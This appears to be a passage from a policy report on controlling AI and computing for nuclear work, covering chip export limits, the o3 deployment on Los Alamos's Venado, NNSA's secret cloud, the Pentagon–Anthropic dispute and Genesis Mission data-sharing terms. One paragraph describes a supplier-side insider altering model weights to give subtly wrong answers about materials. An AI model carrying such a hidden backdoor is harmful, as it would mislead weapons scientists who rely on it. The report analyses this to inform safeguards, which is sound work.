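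Any fixed threshold for training also becomes outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that an expensive AI capability costs about a tenth as much within roughly a year, as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Ball adds that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. Ball would rather regulate the companies that build such models. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would keep a threshold but have experts revise it regularly, lowering it when developers achieve the same performance with less computing. In the 1990s officials had to raise their limits because ordinary computers kept getting faster. Officials setting limits for AI chips have the same reason to raise them, but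 also a reason to lower them as training methods improve.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

The largest recent case of suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reports more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China in the case. Some of this may not be smuggling, since a Chinese company could legally rent chips that stayed in South-East Asia. House Democrats have asked for records of the government's investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

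At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $7 billion would buy about 230,000 chips. A company competing to train the best general-purpose model needs that many, and it suffers if smuggling is slow, expensive or unreliable. If a weapons programme obtained 1% of them, it would have 2,300, about four times as many as the November rule lets a customer rent. So a control that stops 99% of smuggling could hold back the company but not the programme.

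A country can also make its own hardware. In June 2016, 16 months after the first Chinese centres went on the Entity List, the centre in Wuxi unveiled Sunway TaihuLight. It ran on Chinese-designed processors and performed 93 quadrillion calculations a second in the standard test, almost three times as many as Tianhe-2. The listing evidently failed to keep China from having one of the world's leading supercomputers, though it did not cause the project, since China must have started designing the processors well before 2015. When the United States listed the Wuxi centre in 2021, it also added three chip designers, two of which had listed names that included Sunway's Chinese or English name.

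The same thing is now happening with AI chips. James reports that domestic products had taken over much of the Chinese market by the time licensed H200s began to arrive in August 2026, helped by China's own import restrictions. American licensing officers can't block sales to customers that switch to Chinese chips. Iran and North Korea have no comparable chip industry, so they depend on imports for large computers and a restriction would affect them for longer, though either could still run a fault detector on a computer bought in a shop.

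## Who runs the computers that hold secret nuclear data?

A government has much firmer control over a computer it owns than over a chip it licenses for export. It can cut the computer off from outside networks, decide who gets an account and inspect anything a user wants to take away. If a company owns the computer, the government can still keep secret data off it until officials approve its security. This approval, called an authorisation, covers data up to a stated level of secrecy.

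In the US nuclear weapons complex, Los Alamos runs a commercial AI model on a government supercomputer named Venado, and NNSA has authorised a cloud that it set up with Amazon. Private companies supply the chips, the model and the cloud, so the government's control also depends on what those companies can see and what they can withdraw.

### Venado

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado in 2024 with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processors for AI and simulation. Researchers first used it for open science, such as work on materials, disease and the power grid. In January 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced it would install on Venado one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed guards and locked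 metal briefcases containing the weights of the model o3. By late August the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists the ageing of plutonium among the subjects researchers would study there.

Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, calls Venado a "government computing resource". A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for NNSA, so most of the people who run the machine day to day work for a company. Scientists at Los Alamos and the two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, use the model from their desktop computers, much like a chatbot.

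OpenAI developed o3, but the laboratories have a copy of the weights on Venado, a government machine. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, describes this kind of arrangement. The laboratories license a commercial model whose guardrails, the built-in limits on what it will answer, are specially configured for national security work. Customers who send queries to a supplier's own computers lose the model when the supplier turns it off, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. OpenAI cannot remotely turn off the copy on Venado or update it, so each new version needs another delivery.

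Venado has no connection to the internet, and Williams writes that on such machines the model's outputs are available only to the US government. This prevents OpenAI from recording users' questions and training later models on them, which is how suppliers usually learn from their customers. OpenAI could still learn something through its staff. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and consultations with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. A cleared researcher is not allowed to repeat secrets outside, but may well remember that the model was bad at a certain kind of calculation. That knowledge could influence the next commercial model without revealing any nuclear data. In their announcements, OpenAI and the laboratory do not explain what these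 researchers may take back to their ordinary work.

People at hardware suppliers can hold security clearances too. In *That Security Clearance Jensen Huang Wasn't Sure He Had*, McKay (2026) relays a CNN report that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had held a Q clearance, one of the strictest. It was probably for work on simulated nuclear tests, but the clearance alone does not establish which secrets he saw.

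Whether the weights come to contain secret data depends on how the laboratories use the model. A language model that reads a secret report to answer a question does not keep the report in its weights, although the question and answer may be secret. Further training, however, changes the weights. Vox reports that results from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests now serve as training data for AI. If a laboratory trained o3 on these results, the new weights would probably be Restricted Data, and OpenAI could not take them back even though it made the original model.

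According to Vox, closing the network cut off scientific projects that had been running on Venado, and this was a major reason for planning two new machines, one for weapons research and one for less secret science.

### The Secret/Restricted Data cloud

Venado is a single machine in one place, but engineers at the plants that make weapon components also need to exchange designs and test results with the laboratories. On 30 June 2026 NNSA announced a cloud for this purpose, in collaboration with Amazon Web Services (AWS). It can hold Restricted Data up to the Secret level, which is below Top Secret. NNSA (2026) describes it as the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data. NNSA calls its laboratories, plants and other sites the nuclear security enterprise, so the authorization presumably covers all of them and spares each site from approving the system separately.

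The cloud supports product development, simulation and data analysis, and NNSA plans to run its first Genesis Mission projects there. It could help nuclear production most by bringing together records from different sites. For example, two plants that have each recorded only a few failures of the same kind of machine could train one fault detector on both sets of records without any secret reading leaving an approved system. But if officials decided the combined dataset was Top Secret, the plants would have to move it elsewhere.

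Who controls what is less clear in this cloud than on Venado. NNSA's announcement does not identify the owner of the hardware, but it quotes an AWS vice president, David Appel, referring to "our purpose-built government cloud infrastructure", which suggests that Amazon owns the machines. Since 2014, AWS has run separate cloud regions for secret government work, with no link to outside networks. It has not said whether NNSA's cloud is in one of them.

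The announcement does not name an AI model either. If NNSA trains its own models in the cloud, it can keep the weights there under the same protection as the data. If it licenses a commercial model, the supplier will have copies of the original weights elsewhere, as OpenAI does. Users at the laboratories and plants share tools, and NNSA says the system maintains boundaries between them. NNSA does not explain how a user gets permission to cross a boundary, or how anyone moves a result to a less secret network.

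NNSA has also not published what Amazon can learn from running the service. In a commercial cloud, the provider's employees normally repair the machines and plan how many to install. Even if encryption hid all the contents from them, they could probably see which sites were using more computing and when. In a weapons programme, even this information might be sensitive, because a sudden rise in use could reveal that a new project had begun. Officials accepted the remaining risk when they authorised the service, but outsiders cannot judge whether they were right without knowing the terms.

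### Aires Tide

The best public evidence of what the laboratories gain from this access is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle 11 feet long that NNSA announced in June 2026. It carries instruments that measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target, but it is not itself a weapon. NNSA designed it using two supercomputers, Venado and Livermore's El Capitan, before the new cloud opened.

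The engineers connected an AI model to their simulation software. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. If an engineer wanted a structure that would hold the instruments in a certain place without overheating, the AI would run simulations of different structures, compare the results and offer several options. El Capitan calculated the heat flow and vibration. This is automated optimisation, with a language model setting up each trial instead of an engineer. SIGNAL Media names the model as "OpenAI Version 3", presumably o3.

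A 3D printer then made the body from a heat-resistant nickel alloy. It printed seven nested pieces at once in less than six days. In May the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA calls both flights successful, and the team recovered one of the vehicles.

NNSA (2026) claims that the result was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* repeats the cost figure but gives different times. Sandia's researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, nearly five times faster than the usual two years or so. NNSA's figure refers to manufacturing, so it may cover a different part of the work. Turner said the team had comparison data from similar projects, but none of these accounts gives the costs or explains what the comparison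 includes, so the only source for the savings is the organisation that ran the project and wants to do more like it.

Even if the savings are real, AI did not produce all of them. Printing seven pieces together saved time and money no matter how the engineers arrived at the design. Sandia also describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator not meant for production, so the team avoided much of the testing that makes real weapons components slow and expensive. A half-size model falling from a balloon is exposed to much gentler conditions than a warhead returning from space.

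It is also hard to tell how much the secret computers contributed. Turner describes a design that came from simulations, and does not mention any archive of secret measurements. An aerospace company with a commercial model, a large computer and the same printer might have done something similar, although Turner says the laboratories moved faster than industry. NNSA credits the project to the Genesis Mission, but Sandia dates the start of the work to October 2025, a month before the president launched that programme.

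Aires Tide shows that engineers at the weapons laboratories can use a commercial model for real design work on machines the government controls. Turner said the hard part was getting design files to all the partners' sites. The new cloud should make that easier, and may help production more than a better model would.

Williams expects the Genesis Mission to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. He wants the United States to be able to make new kinds of nuclear weapon quickly, and argues that this ability would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage. But a rival could just as easily respond by speeding up its own programme. The controls on Venado keep other countries from using the laboratories' work, but do not limit what the United States makes with it.

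### Ways into a closed system

An isolated network protects only the data that stays on it. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jacob Wentz accepts that secret weapons systems are on closed networks but worries about the unclassified systems around them. Researchers prepare data, train models and share files on those systems, where security is looser. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) reports that it has had a chatbot for sensitive but unclassified questions since May 2024. An intruder who saw a year of those questions could learn what the laboratory is working on, even if each question is harmless by itself.

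Wentz also worries about the number of partners. Every company or cloud service that receives laboratory data gives attackers another place to look for it, and they will choose the one with the weakest security. He cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect data from valuable targets. The danger is greatest for the American Science Cloud, a proposed system for sharing scientific data among government, companies and universities.

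Wentz also fears that an ordinary theft could turn into a nuclear crisis. If Chinese hackers broke into a laboratory's unclassified computers to steal a company's model weights, American officials could mistake the theft for an attempt to spy on nuclear weapons and retaliate much more strongly than they would over commercial theft. He notes that the risk of such retaliation might also deter some attackers. He gives no case in which such a mistake has happened, so his argument doesn't show how likely one is.

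The arrangements at Los Alamos partly address this criticism. Hackers who broke into OpenAI might steal the original weights of o3, but they would not find the questions that weapons scientists had asked on Venado. The laboratory keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tape, off any accessible network. Wentz similarly recommends that the American Science Cloud check the identity of everyone who joins, and that the most sensitive data never leave the laboratories. The new NNSA cloud may even reduce the risk if it replaces improvised ways of moving files between sites.

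But isolating a system does not protect it from a model that was tampered with before delivery. Armed guards can stop someone from stealing a briefcase of model weights on the way to Los Alamos, but they cannot tell whether a spy at the supplier has altered the model to give subtly wrong answers about certain materials. Nobody can find such a fault by reading the weights, so the laboratory would have to test the model on problems whose answers it already knows. A shared cloud also increases the damage that a spy with a clearance could do, because that person may be able to reach records from several sites. The boundaries NNSA sets within the system therefore matter as much as the barrier around it.

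### A few suppliers

HPE and Nvidia supplied Venado and will supply the next two Los Alamos machines, Mission and Vision, according to NNSA (2026). Amazon is the cloud partner, and OpenAI provides the model on Venado. The government owns or authorises the machines but depends on a few companies to build them and develop what runs on them.

The weapons laboratories have long relied on companies for computers. Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines in the 1940s and installed a Cray-1, one of the earliest supercomputers, in 1976. The laboratories have always needed the largest computers, which few firms have ever been able to build. But Aric Hagberg, who heads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that on a large scale the laboratory was for the first time "not in a leadership role". Companies develop AI models for commercial customers, and the weapons laboratories then adapt them.

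Dependence also grows quickly once people start to use a system. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said he was surprised by how fast staff came to rely on the model on Venado. Suppliers have commercial reasons to encourage this. On the day NNSA announced its cloud, AWS offered American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, as Konkel (2026) reports in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. Credits reduce the initial cost of using a provider, but an agency that has built its tools around that provider may find it expensive to switch.

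The government's dependence on a supplier varies with what it has bought. If HPE stopped doing business with Los Alamos, Venado would continue to run until it needed parts that the laboratory could not get elsewhere. But supercomputers there now last only three to five years, so the laboratory would soon have to buy another. The laboratory could also physically keep running its copy of o3 after a dispute with OpenAI, although the licence might forbid this. A cloud offers less protection if the provider owns the machines, because the government relies on the provider to operate them every day. For work that cannot stop, this is a good reason to prefer a computer the government owns, even if a cloud is cheaper.

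### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test of this dependence came in early 2026, in a dispute that began at the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

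Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems and label the company a supply chain risk, according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*. He said it had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to force Anthropic to drop the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they treat the model as both too risky to keep and too important to lose.

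On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk on 5 March, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Governments usually reserve such measures for companies from hostile countries. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Hegseth told Congress the company's restrictions on use were themselves a security risk, and that he did not rely on any suspicion of foreign control.

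This reasoning has some force, because a commander needs to know in advance that a system will work, and a supplier that can refuse a task in an emergency is a weakness. But almost every supplier sets terms, including OpenAI, which had promised to review the laboratories' nuclear uses of its model. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network shortly after the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. If that is accurate, the Pentagon objected less to what Anthropic's limits covered than to how they were worded or who would interpret them.

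The dispute reached the nuclear laboratories, though its known effect there is modest. Amodei argued that the Pentagon's label had "a narrow scope" and covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On that reading, it did not apply to the laboratories' work for DOE, which is a separate department. The president's order, however, applied to DOE. Anthropic had models at national laboratories, and NNSA had worked with the company on a tool to detect dangerous nuclear questions. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Salem's article does not establish that any laboratory lost a tool or stopped a project. Venado was running OpenAI's model, which the order did not cover.

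The military had more to lose from removing Claude. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes an analyst who expected the removal to be "painful" because the armed forces had used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

In this case the customer's own government ordered the break, whereas discussions of vendor dependence usually assume that the supplier will withdraw. Having the weights on a closed machine would not have let a laboratory keep using Claude, because the order banned the technology wherever it ran. A laboratory can prepare for either a supplier's withdrawal or a government ban by having a second company's model approved and tested on the same network, and by keeping its data and simulation software in forms that any model can use.

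The supplier also has trouble enforcing its terms on a closed network. The isolation that protects nuclear secrets also prevents OpenAI from seeing what scientists ask on Venado, unless the laboratory shows OpenAI's cleared researchers. This leaves the government to report on whether it is keeping its own promises. OpenAI can refuse to deliver the next version and can build limits into the weights, but the laboratories already have a version with guardrails configured for their work.

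## On what terms should governments share nuclear data and computing?

The US government is a customer when Los Alamos runs OpenAI's model on Venado, but in the Genesis Mission it is mainly a supplier, giving companies, universities and laboratories access to federal data and computers. NNSA plans to run its own Genesis projects in its cloud for secret data, but DOE intends its main research awards for unclassified work. For these awards, the conditions of access provide much of the control that secrecy law and export licences provide elsewhere. A supplier can also ask for things that a licensing officer cannot, such as a share in the finished model.

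### The executive order

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Secretary of Energy to build a shared platform for research with AI. The platform is to provide federal, open and proprietary datasets, along with synthetic data, which are artificial examples that DOE's computers generate. It is also to provide computing from the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services, AI models built for particular sciences, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own. Nuclear energy is one of six priority fields, and the resources the order brings together include production plants and national security sites.

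The order leaves the Secretary to write the conditions of access. These must include standard data-use and model-sharing agreements, which are contracts on what a recipient may do with a dataset or model. The Secretary must also set a policy on who owns the results, including inventions from AI-directed experiments. Outsiders must follow uniform security rules and comply with classification, privacy and export law, and DOE must vet them before giving them access. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that DOE turns away could not sue under it.

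The order's deadlines suggest that the White House wanted a working platform before it settled the terms for sharing it. The Secretary had 90 days to identify computers, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 270 days, or until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a working platform. The order set no deadline for the vetting procedures or the sharing agreements.

### What existed by December 2026

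Computing was the easy part to provide because DOE already had the supercomputers. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, puts their combined speed at more than 4 × 10^21 low-precision operations a second. At that speed, they could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for the largest general-purpose models, in about 42 minutes. Nobody will run them all as one machine, and other scientists need them too, but the government can clearly supply far more computing than a specialised nuclear model requires.

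DOE first showed the platform to the public in July, in a pre-recorded demonstration at a summit in Washington. According to Bordoloi (2026), users will reach commercial AI models through a single gateway and connect them to laboratory datasets and simulation software. The platform's American Science Cloud links the laboratories' data, models and computers. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the first round of funding gives 342 organisations access to the cloud. The cloud's own website, the Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud*, describes more limited use, by science teams working with early prototypes. Dille's *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (2026) reports that by 3 December the department was also deploying AI agents across its laboratories.

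The data lagged behind the computing. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the programme, said that making existing datasets "AI-ready" still required a huge amount of effort (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Before a developer can train on old records, somebody has to clean them, put them into a common format and document where they came from. The data is the more important half of the offer for nuclear production, where records are scarcer than computing.

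Funding was also uncertain. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft capped Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $468 million. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Gil was denying reports that his office had diverted other research funds to the programme. Companies had committed $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to their models, and about 70 organisations had joined the programme's consortium. Gil calls such partnerships important because public funds are limited. This weakens the government's bargaining position as a supplier, since it is asking companies for help while setting the terms on which they may use its data.

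### What the Prometheus partners pool

The largest Genesis award went to Prometheus, a nuclear project led by Idaho National Laboratory with 32 partners. It is to receive $60 million in federal funds over three years, if Congress provides the money. That is a fifth of what DOE had expected in March to spend on all the awards in the competition. The partners include three other national laboratories, four universities, the reactor vendors Westinghouse and GE Vernova, several newer reactor companies, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). The partners want AI to help design, license, build and run reactors under human supervision, and to halve both the time it takes to deploy a reactor and the cost of operating it. The project also covers fuel fabrication and the management of old nuclear documents.

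Idaho National Laboratory supplies old nuclear records, laboratory data and measurements from reactors on its site, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *INL NVIDIA join nuclear AI project*. Engineers will use the measurements to check digital twins, simulations that follow a particular real machine. The laboratory also contributes its simulation software, which Nvidia's chips are meant to speed up. It describes the companies' data in general terms as proprietary design data. The companies also provide more than $200 million as their share of the costs and $30 million in capital, almost four times the federal contribution.

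Most of this is reactor data, which has little to do with making weapons material, but some other nuclear work in Genesis is more closely related to it. One focus area in *Overview of NE Focus Areas in DOEs Genesis AI Initiative* (Vilim, 2026) covers the design and licensing of fuel cycle facilities, which normally include enrichment and reprocessing plants. Another would convert old nuclear documents into a form that machines can use. The Idaho site once reprocessed used fuel for the government, so its archives may well hold process details that nobody has looked at for decades. Reviewers will need to find these details before anyone gives the documents to a model.

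### The terms in DOE's sample contracts

When DOE announced the award in July 2026, it still had to negotiate terms with Prometheus and the other winners. The starting point is public in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), but the final terms for Prometheus may differ. These samples matter mainly for the companies and universities, because the laboratories get their money through their existing contracts with DOE. A company would sign one agreement with DOE and another with the laboratory it works with, usually with a data-use agreement attached.

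*The Genesis Mission* (2026), a call for applications from the Department of Energy (DOE), bars foreign organisations from taking part without a waiver, and bars companies owned or controlled by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Belarus entirely. The work must happen in the United States unless DOE agrees otherwise. Lead researchers disclose their foreign connections, and nobody can appeal DOE's decision about the risk they pose. Individual researchers do not have to be American citizens or permanent residents, so a foreign engineer can join a project but may still need government approval, under Part 810 or another export rule, to open a controlled file.

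The partners can choose between an open arrangement and a closed one. In the open one, they promise not to exchange proprietary information, and they publish the data they prepare and the model they train, including its weights, under an open-source licence. In the closed one, each partner can mark what it produces as protected for five years, after which the government may publish what it has received. Data that a company developed earlier at its own expense stay protected. But if a fuel company cleans up its old pump records as part of the project, the cleaned version might count as project data and lose its protection after five years.

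Unlike secrecy law and Part 810, the sample contracts explicitly mention model weights. They classify weights, prompts, outputs and test sets as "AI artifacts", subject to the same controls as the datasets.

Ownership is less settled for a model that the partners have trained further on project data. One option gives the weights to whoever did the training, and another makes them joint property. Under a third, the laboratory owns the model's architecture and the training code, while the company owns the weights. Because the architecture is often a standard design, the company would then own most of what the model had learned from the government's records. The government would keep a free licence to use the weights for its own purposes. This may be a fair exchange for the company's computing and staff, but DOE should agree to it knowingly. For a model trained on sensitive process data, the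 laboratory should own the weights.

Another clause gives American companies a head start. For two years after a project ends, a partner needs DOE's approval to share unpublished data or rights in the results with foreign-owned organisations. The clause exempts free licences to the general public. A partner would therefore need permission to sell a fuel model to a Japanese manufacturer, but could release it free to everyone, including users in China, if the laboratory agreed and no other rule prohibited it. The exemption makes sense for trade policy because a free release gives no particular foreign competitor an advantage, but for non-proliferation it has the same weakness as Part 810's exemption for published technology.

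The contract relies on other clauses to prevent dangerous releases. Before releasing a model that could enable serious harm, the partners must have testers try to misuse it, and they may restrict who gets it or keep it private. Its examples of serious harm are designing pathogens, making chemical weapons and attacking infrastructure. The contract does not mention enriching uranium, although its definition of high-risk AI is broad enough to include it. Adding a nuclear example would be easy and would help a reactor engineer with no background in non-proliferation recognize what to look for.

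### Classification by registered mail

DOE intends these contracts for unclassified research that anyone may eventually read, but a project could produce secrets by accident. So a partner that generates information on producing or using special nuclear material, or on nuclear energy, must send it by registered mail to DOE's classification office. The partner must do this within 180 days of first having reason to believe that the information is useful for these purposes. The partner must restrict access until the office clears the information, but for no longer than 90 days after the office receives it.

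Read literally, this covers nearly everything Prometheus is supposed to produce. The two periods together can last 270 days, about as long as one of the programme's smaller projects. An AI team may retrain its model dozens of times in that time, and the contract does not specify whether each new version needs its own envelope.

Under DOE's general rules, new information of this kind stays secret until the office decides. Under the sample contract, the partner may share it if the office has not replied after 90 days. But the office's silence ends only a contractual duty and cannot remove information from the legal category of Restricted Data, so a company could follow its contract and still publish a nuclear secret. A better procedure would have a classification officer join the project at the start and agree with the team which kinds of results need review.

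DOE enforces the terms mostly through money and access. It can withhold payments, exclude a person or end the agreement, and its auditors can inspect the records. Withholding payments is a weak threat against companies that put in more than they receive, so losing access to the laboratory's data probably matters more to them. The contract also makes any forbidden transfer "null and void", which helps in a dispute over ownership but does not bring back a copied file.

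### Atomic Canyon and two public archives

Atomic Canyon, a Californian company that makes AI search tools for the nuclear industry, shows how different the terms can be when the documents are already public. It worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to train models on the NRC's public archive, which holds millions of pages of licence applications, inspection reports and letters. Standard search tools handle these documents poorly because the text is full of abbreviations and part numbers that rarely appear elsewhere. Anyone could download the documents, so the scarce resources the government supplied were time on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer and help from the laboratory's scientists.

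A data-use agreement would have protected little in that case because the records were public. The more relevant question was whether one company should get public computing to build a product from them. The government can address this by offering competitors the same terms or by asking for something in return, such as open publication of the basic models.

In 2025 the company also made an agreement with the IAEA, whose position differs from the NRC's. The agency publishes guidance and technical reports, which a company could index in much the same way. But it also holds confidential information that states have given its inspectors about their nuclear material and plants. States provide this on the understanding that the agency will protect it, and many would object if a company from one member state trained a model on it. Such agreements should therefore be clearly limited to published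 documents and exclude safeguards records, even if those records would improve the model. The agency also answers to governments that compete with one another, so it has more reason than the NRC to avoid favouring one country's supplier.

### Does AI licensing hand nuclear data to technology companies?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects that using generative AI in nuclear licensing gives sensitive nuclear data to AI companies. A licence application can include detailed drawings, safety calculations and security plans. An applicant who uses a commercial language model to draft the application, or a regulator who uses one to review it, has to give the model those documents. The AI company could then obtain material that its competitors and most governments have never seen.

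Under DOE's sample terms, partners may use only cloud services that they have approved in advance and that prevent the provider from keeping the data or training on it. Nobody may upload protected or sensitive data to a generative AI service unless the data's owner agrees and the service is set not to learn from it. Partners need written authorisation to give each other export-controlled or classified data. These terms apply to Genesis projects, so they do not bind a reactor company that uses a chatbot to write its own application.

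Industry and the laboratories reply mainly that nuclear power takes too long and costs too much, and that AI can shorten the paperwork while people still make the decisions. Idaho's director, John Wagner, promises speed together with an "uncompromising commitment to safety and technical rigor". These replies do not address the concern about sharing data, because checking every page of an application for errors does not stop the pages from reaching a cloud provider.

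The objection is weaker against a provider that only rents out machines, because a contract can forbid it to look at the data and an auditor can check the settings. It is stronger against a company that helps build the model, which has to work with the data and may own the resulting weights. Amazon and Nvidia are both partners in Prometheus, and how much they learn will depend on their exact roles. An applicant worried about this can run a downloadable model on its own computers, though that model might be less capable.

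### Secrets from public documents

Even a careful release policy may fail if governments review documents one at a time. Workshops held by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, found that models may combine scattered public documents into sensitive knowledge. One report might give the dimensions of a component, another the properties of a material, and a third why an early design failed. A model could connect these facts for a user who lacks the skill Howard Morland used to write his hydrogen bomb article.

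Reviewers cannot find every dangerous combination of documents by reading more carefully. An archive of one million documents contains about 500 billion possible pairs, and a dangerous combination may involve three or more documents. Under Department of Energy guidance, researchers should have their data reviewed for export control and security before sharing them outside a project. This is sensible, but each dataset is still reviewed separately. A reviewer could instead give a capable model the documents that are already public, let specialists question it, and then repeat the exercise with the new documents added. If the answers on a sensitive subject improve noticeably, the release carries a risk that reviewers could not have found on any single page. The result would hold only for that model, and a better one next year might be able to give the same answers from fewer documents. The test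 is worth the effort for enrichment and reprocessing documents but not for pump manuals.

AI companies and the government have also tried to restrict models' answers instead of access to documents, as with NNSA and Anthropic's tool for detecting dangerous nuclear questions. Such filters fail for open-weight models because users can remove them. DOE plans to support open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative, launched on 7 August 2026 (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2025), and has asked researchers and companies for advice on it (Bennet, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). A cautious rule would be to train these models only on data that DOE would be willing to publish in full, and to test them with questions about sensitive processes before release.

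### Four forms of access

Open release is the cheapest way to share data because the government prepares and reviews them only once. Anyone can then use the data, including small companies, foreign regulators and critics who want to check a model's results, but the government can no longer control who has a copy. Open release suits data from a laboratory that ran ordinary pumps until they broke. It could also suit some waste data. Savannah River National Laboratory is using AI to understand the gases that escape when a plant turns nuclear waste into glass, so that the plant can run longer without stopping. Gas measurements alone probably reveal little about past weapons production, but a full chemical record of weapons waste might reveal more, so someone should check it before it is published.

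With registered access, users identify themselves, sign an agreement and get only the files they need, while the system logs what they open. The sample contracts for Genesis mostly work this way. Registration keeps out anonymous users and gives the government someone to hold responsible. Vetting takes staff time, and long waits can drive away the small firms that most need the data. The main limitation is that an approved user can usually still copy the files. Registration therefore works best with users who have something to lose, such as a reactor vendor that wants to keep its contracts, and works poorly against spies.

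In a secure room, developers work with the data where it is held instead of having it sent to them. The room can be physical, or it can be a remote connection that shows files on a screen and blocks downloads. Staff check everything that leaves. This protects the original records much better, but work is slow and somebody has to pay for the computers and the staff. NNSA's cloud for secret data is a very strict version.

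The difficulty comes when the developer wants to take the finished model away, because staff can't check a file of weights by reading it, as they can a table of results. They could keep the model inside and let outsiders send it a limited number of questions. That would work for planning fuel reloads but would be awkward for a fault detector, which has to watch a machine continuously. If the detector is for ordinary equipment, staff can test whether the weights reveal training data and accept the remaining risk. A detector trained on sensitive process data should go only to sites already permitted to hold those data.

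Synthetic data look like a way around all this, because a developer can work with artificial records and never see the real ones. They are useful for writing and debugging software. But a program that generates artificial records from real ones may reproduce some of the originals. One defence, differential privacy, adds random noise so that removing any single record would hardly change the result. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

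P(result in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S | D′)

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Hospitals have reason to like this guarantee, because a patient's secret lies in one record. In an enrichment plant, the secret is often what all the records have in common, such as the normal vibration of a certain centrifuge. Differential privacy is designed to preserve exactly that kind of general pattern. Synthetic records realistic enough to train a good centrifuge fault detector would therefore be almost as sensitive as the real ones. DOE's sample contract calls for tests of whether a model has memorised its data, but it puts them in the clause on personal and health information. Plant data need such tests too.

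These forms can also be combined. A developer could write a program on synthetic data at home, bring it into a secure room to train on real records, and hand the finished model to an approved plant. FedScoop reports that the Genesis consortium has set up working groups on data governance and federated data sharing. In a federated system, owners keep their data in place and let others use it through a common network. This would appeal to competing fuel companies, because each could contribute data on its few pump failures without handing over its archive. The companies would still have to agree on who owns the shared model.

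Registered access is enough for data on the cooling pump, and the government may help most by acting as a neutral host that the companies trust more than they trust each other. Reprocessing data justify the expense of a secure room even when they are unclassified, because few people have a legitimate use for them and a leak could help a country separate plutonium.

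## Who should hold the data used to test nuclear AI?

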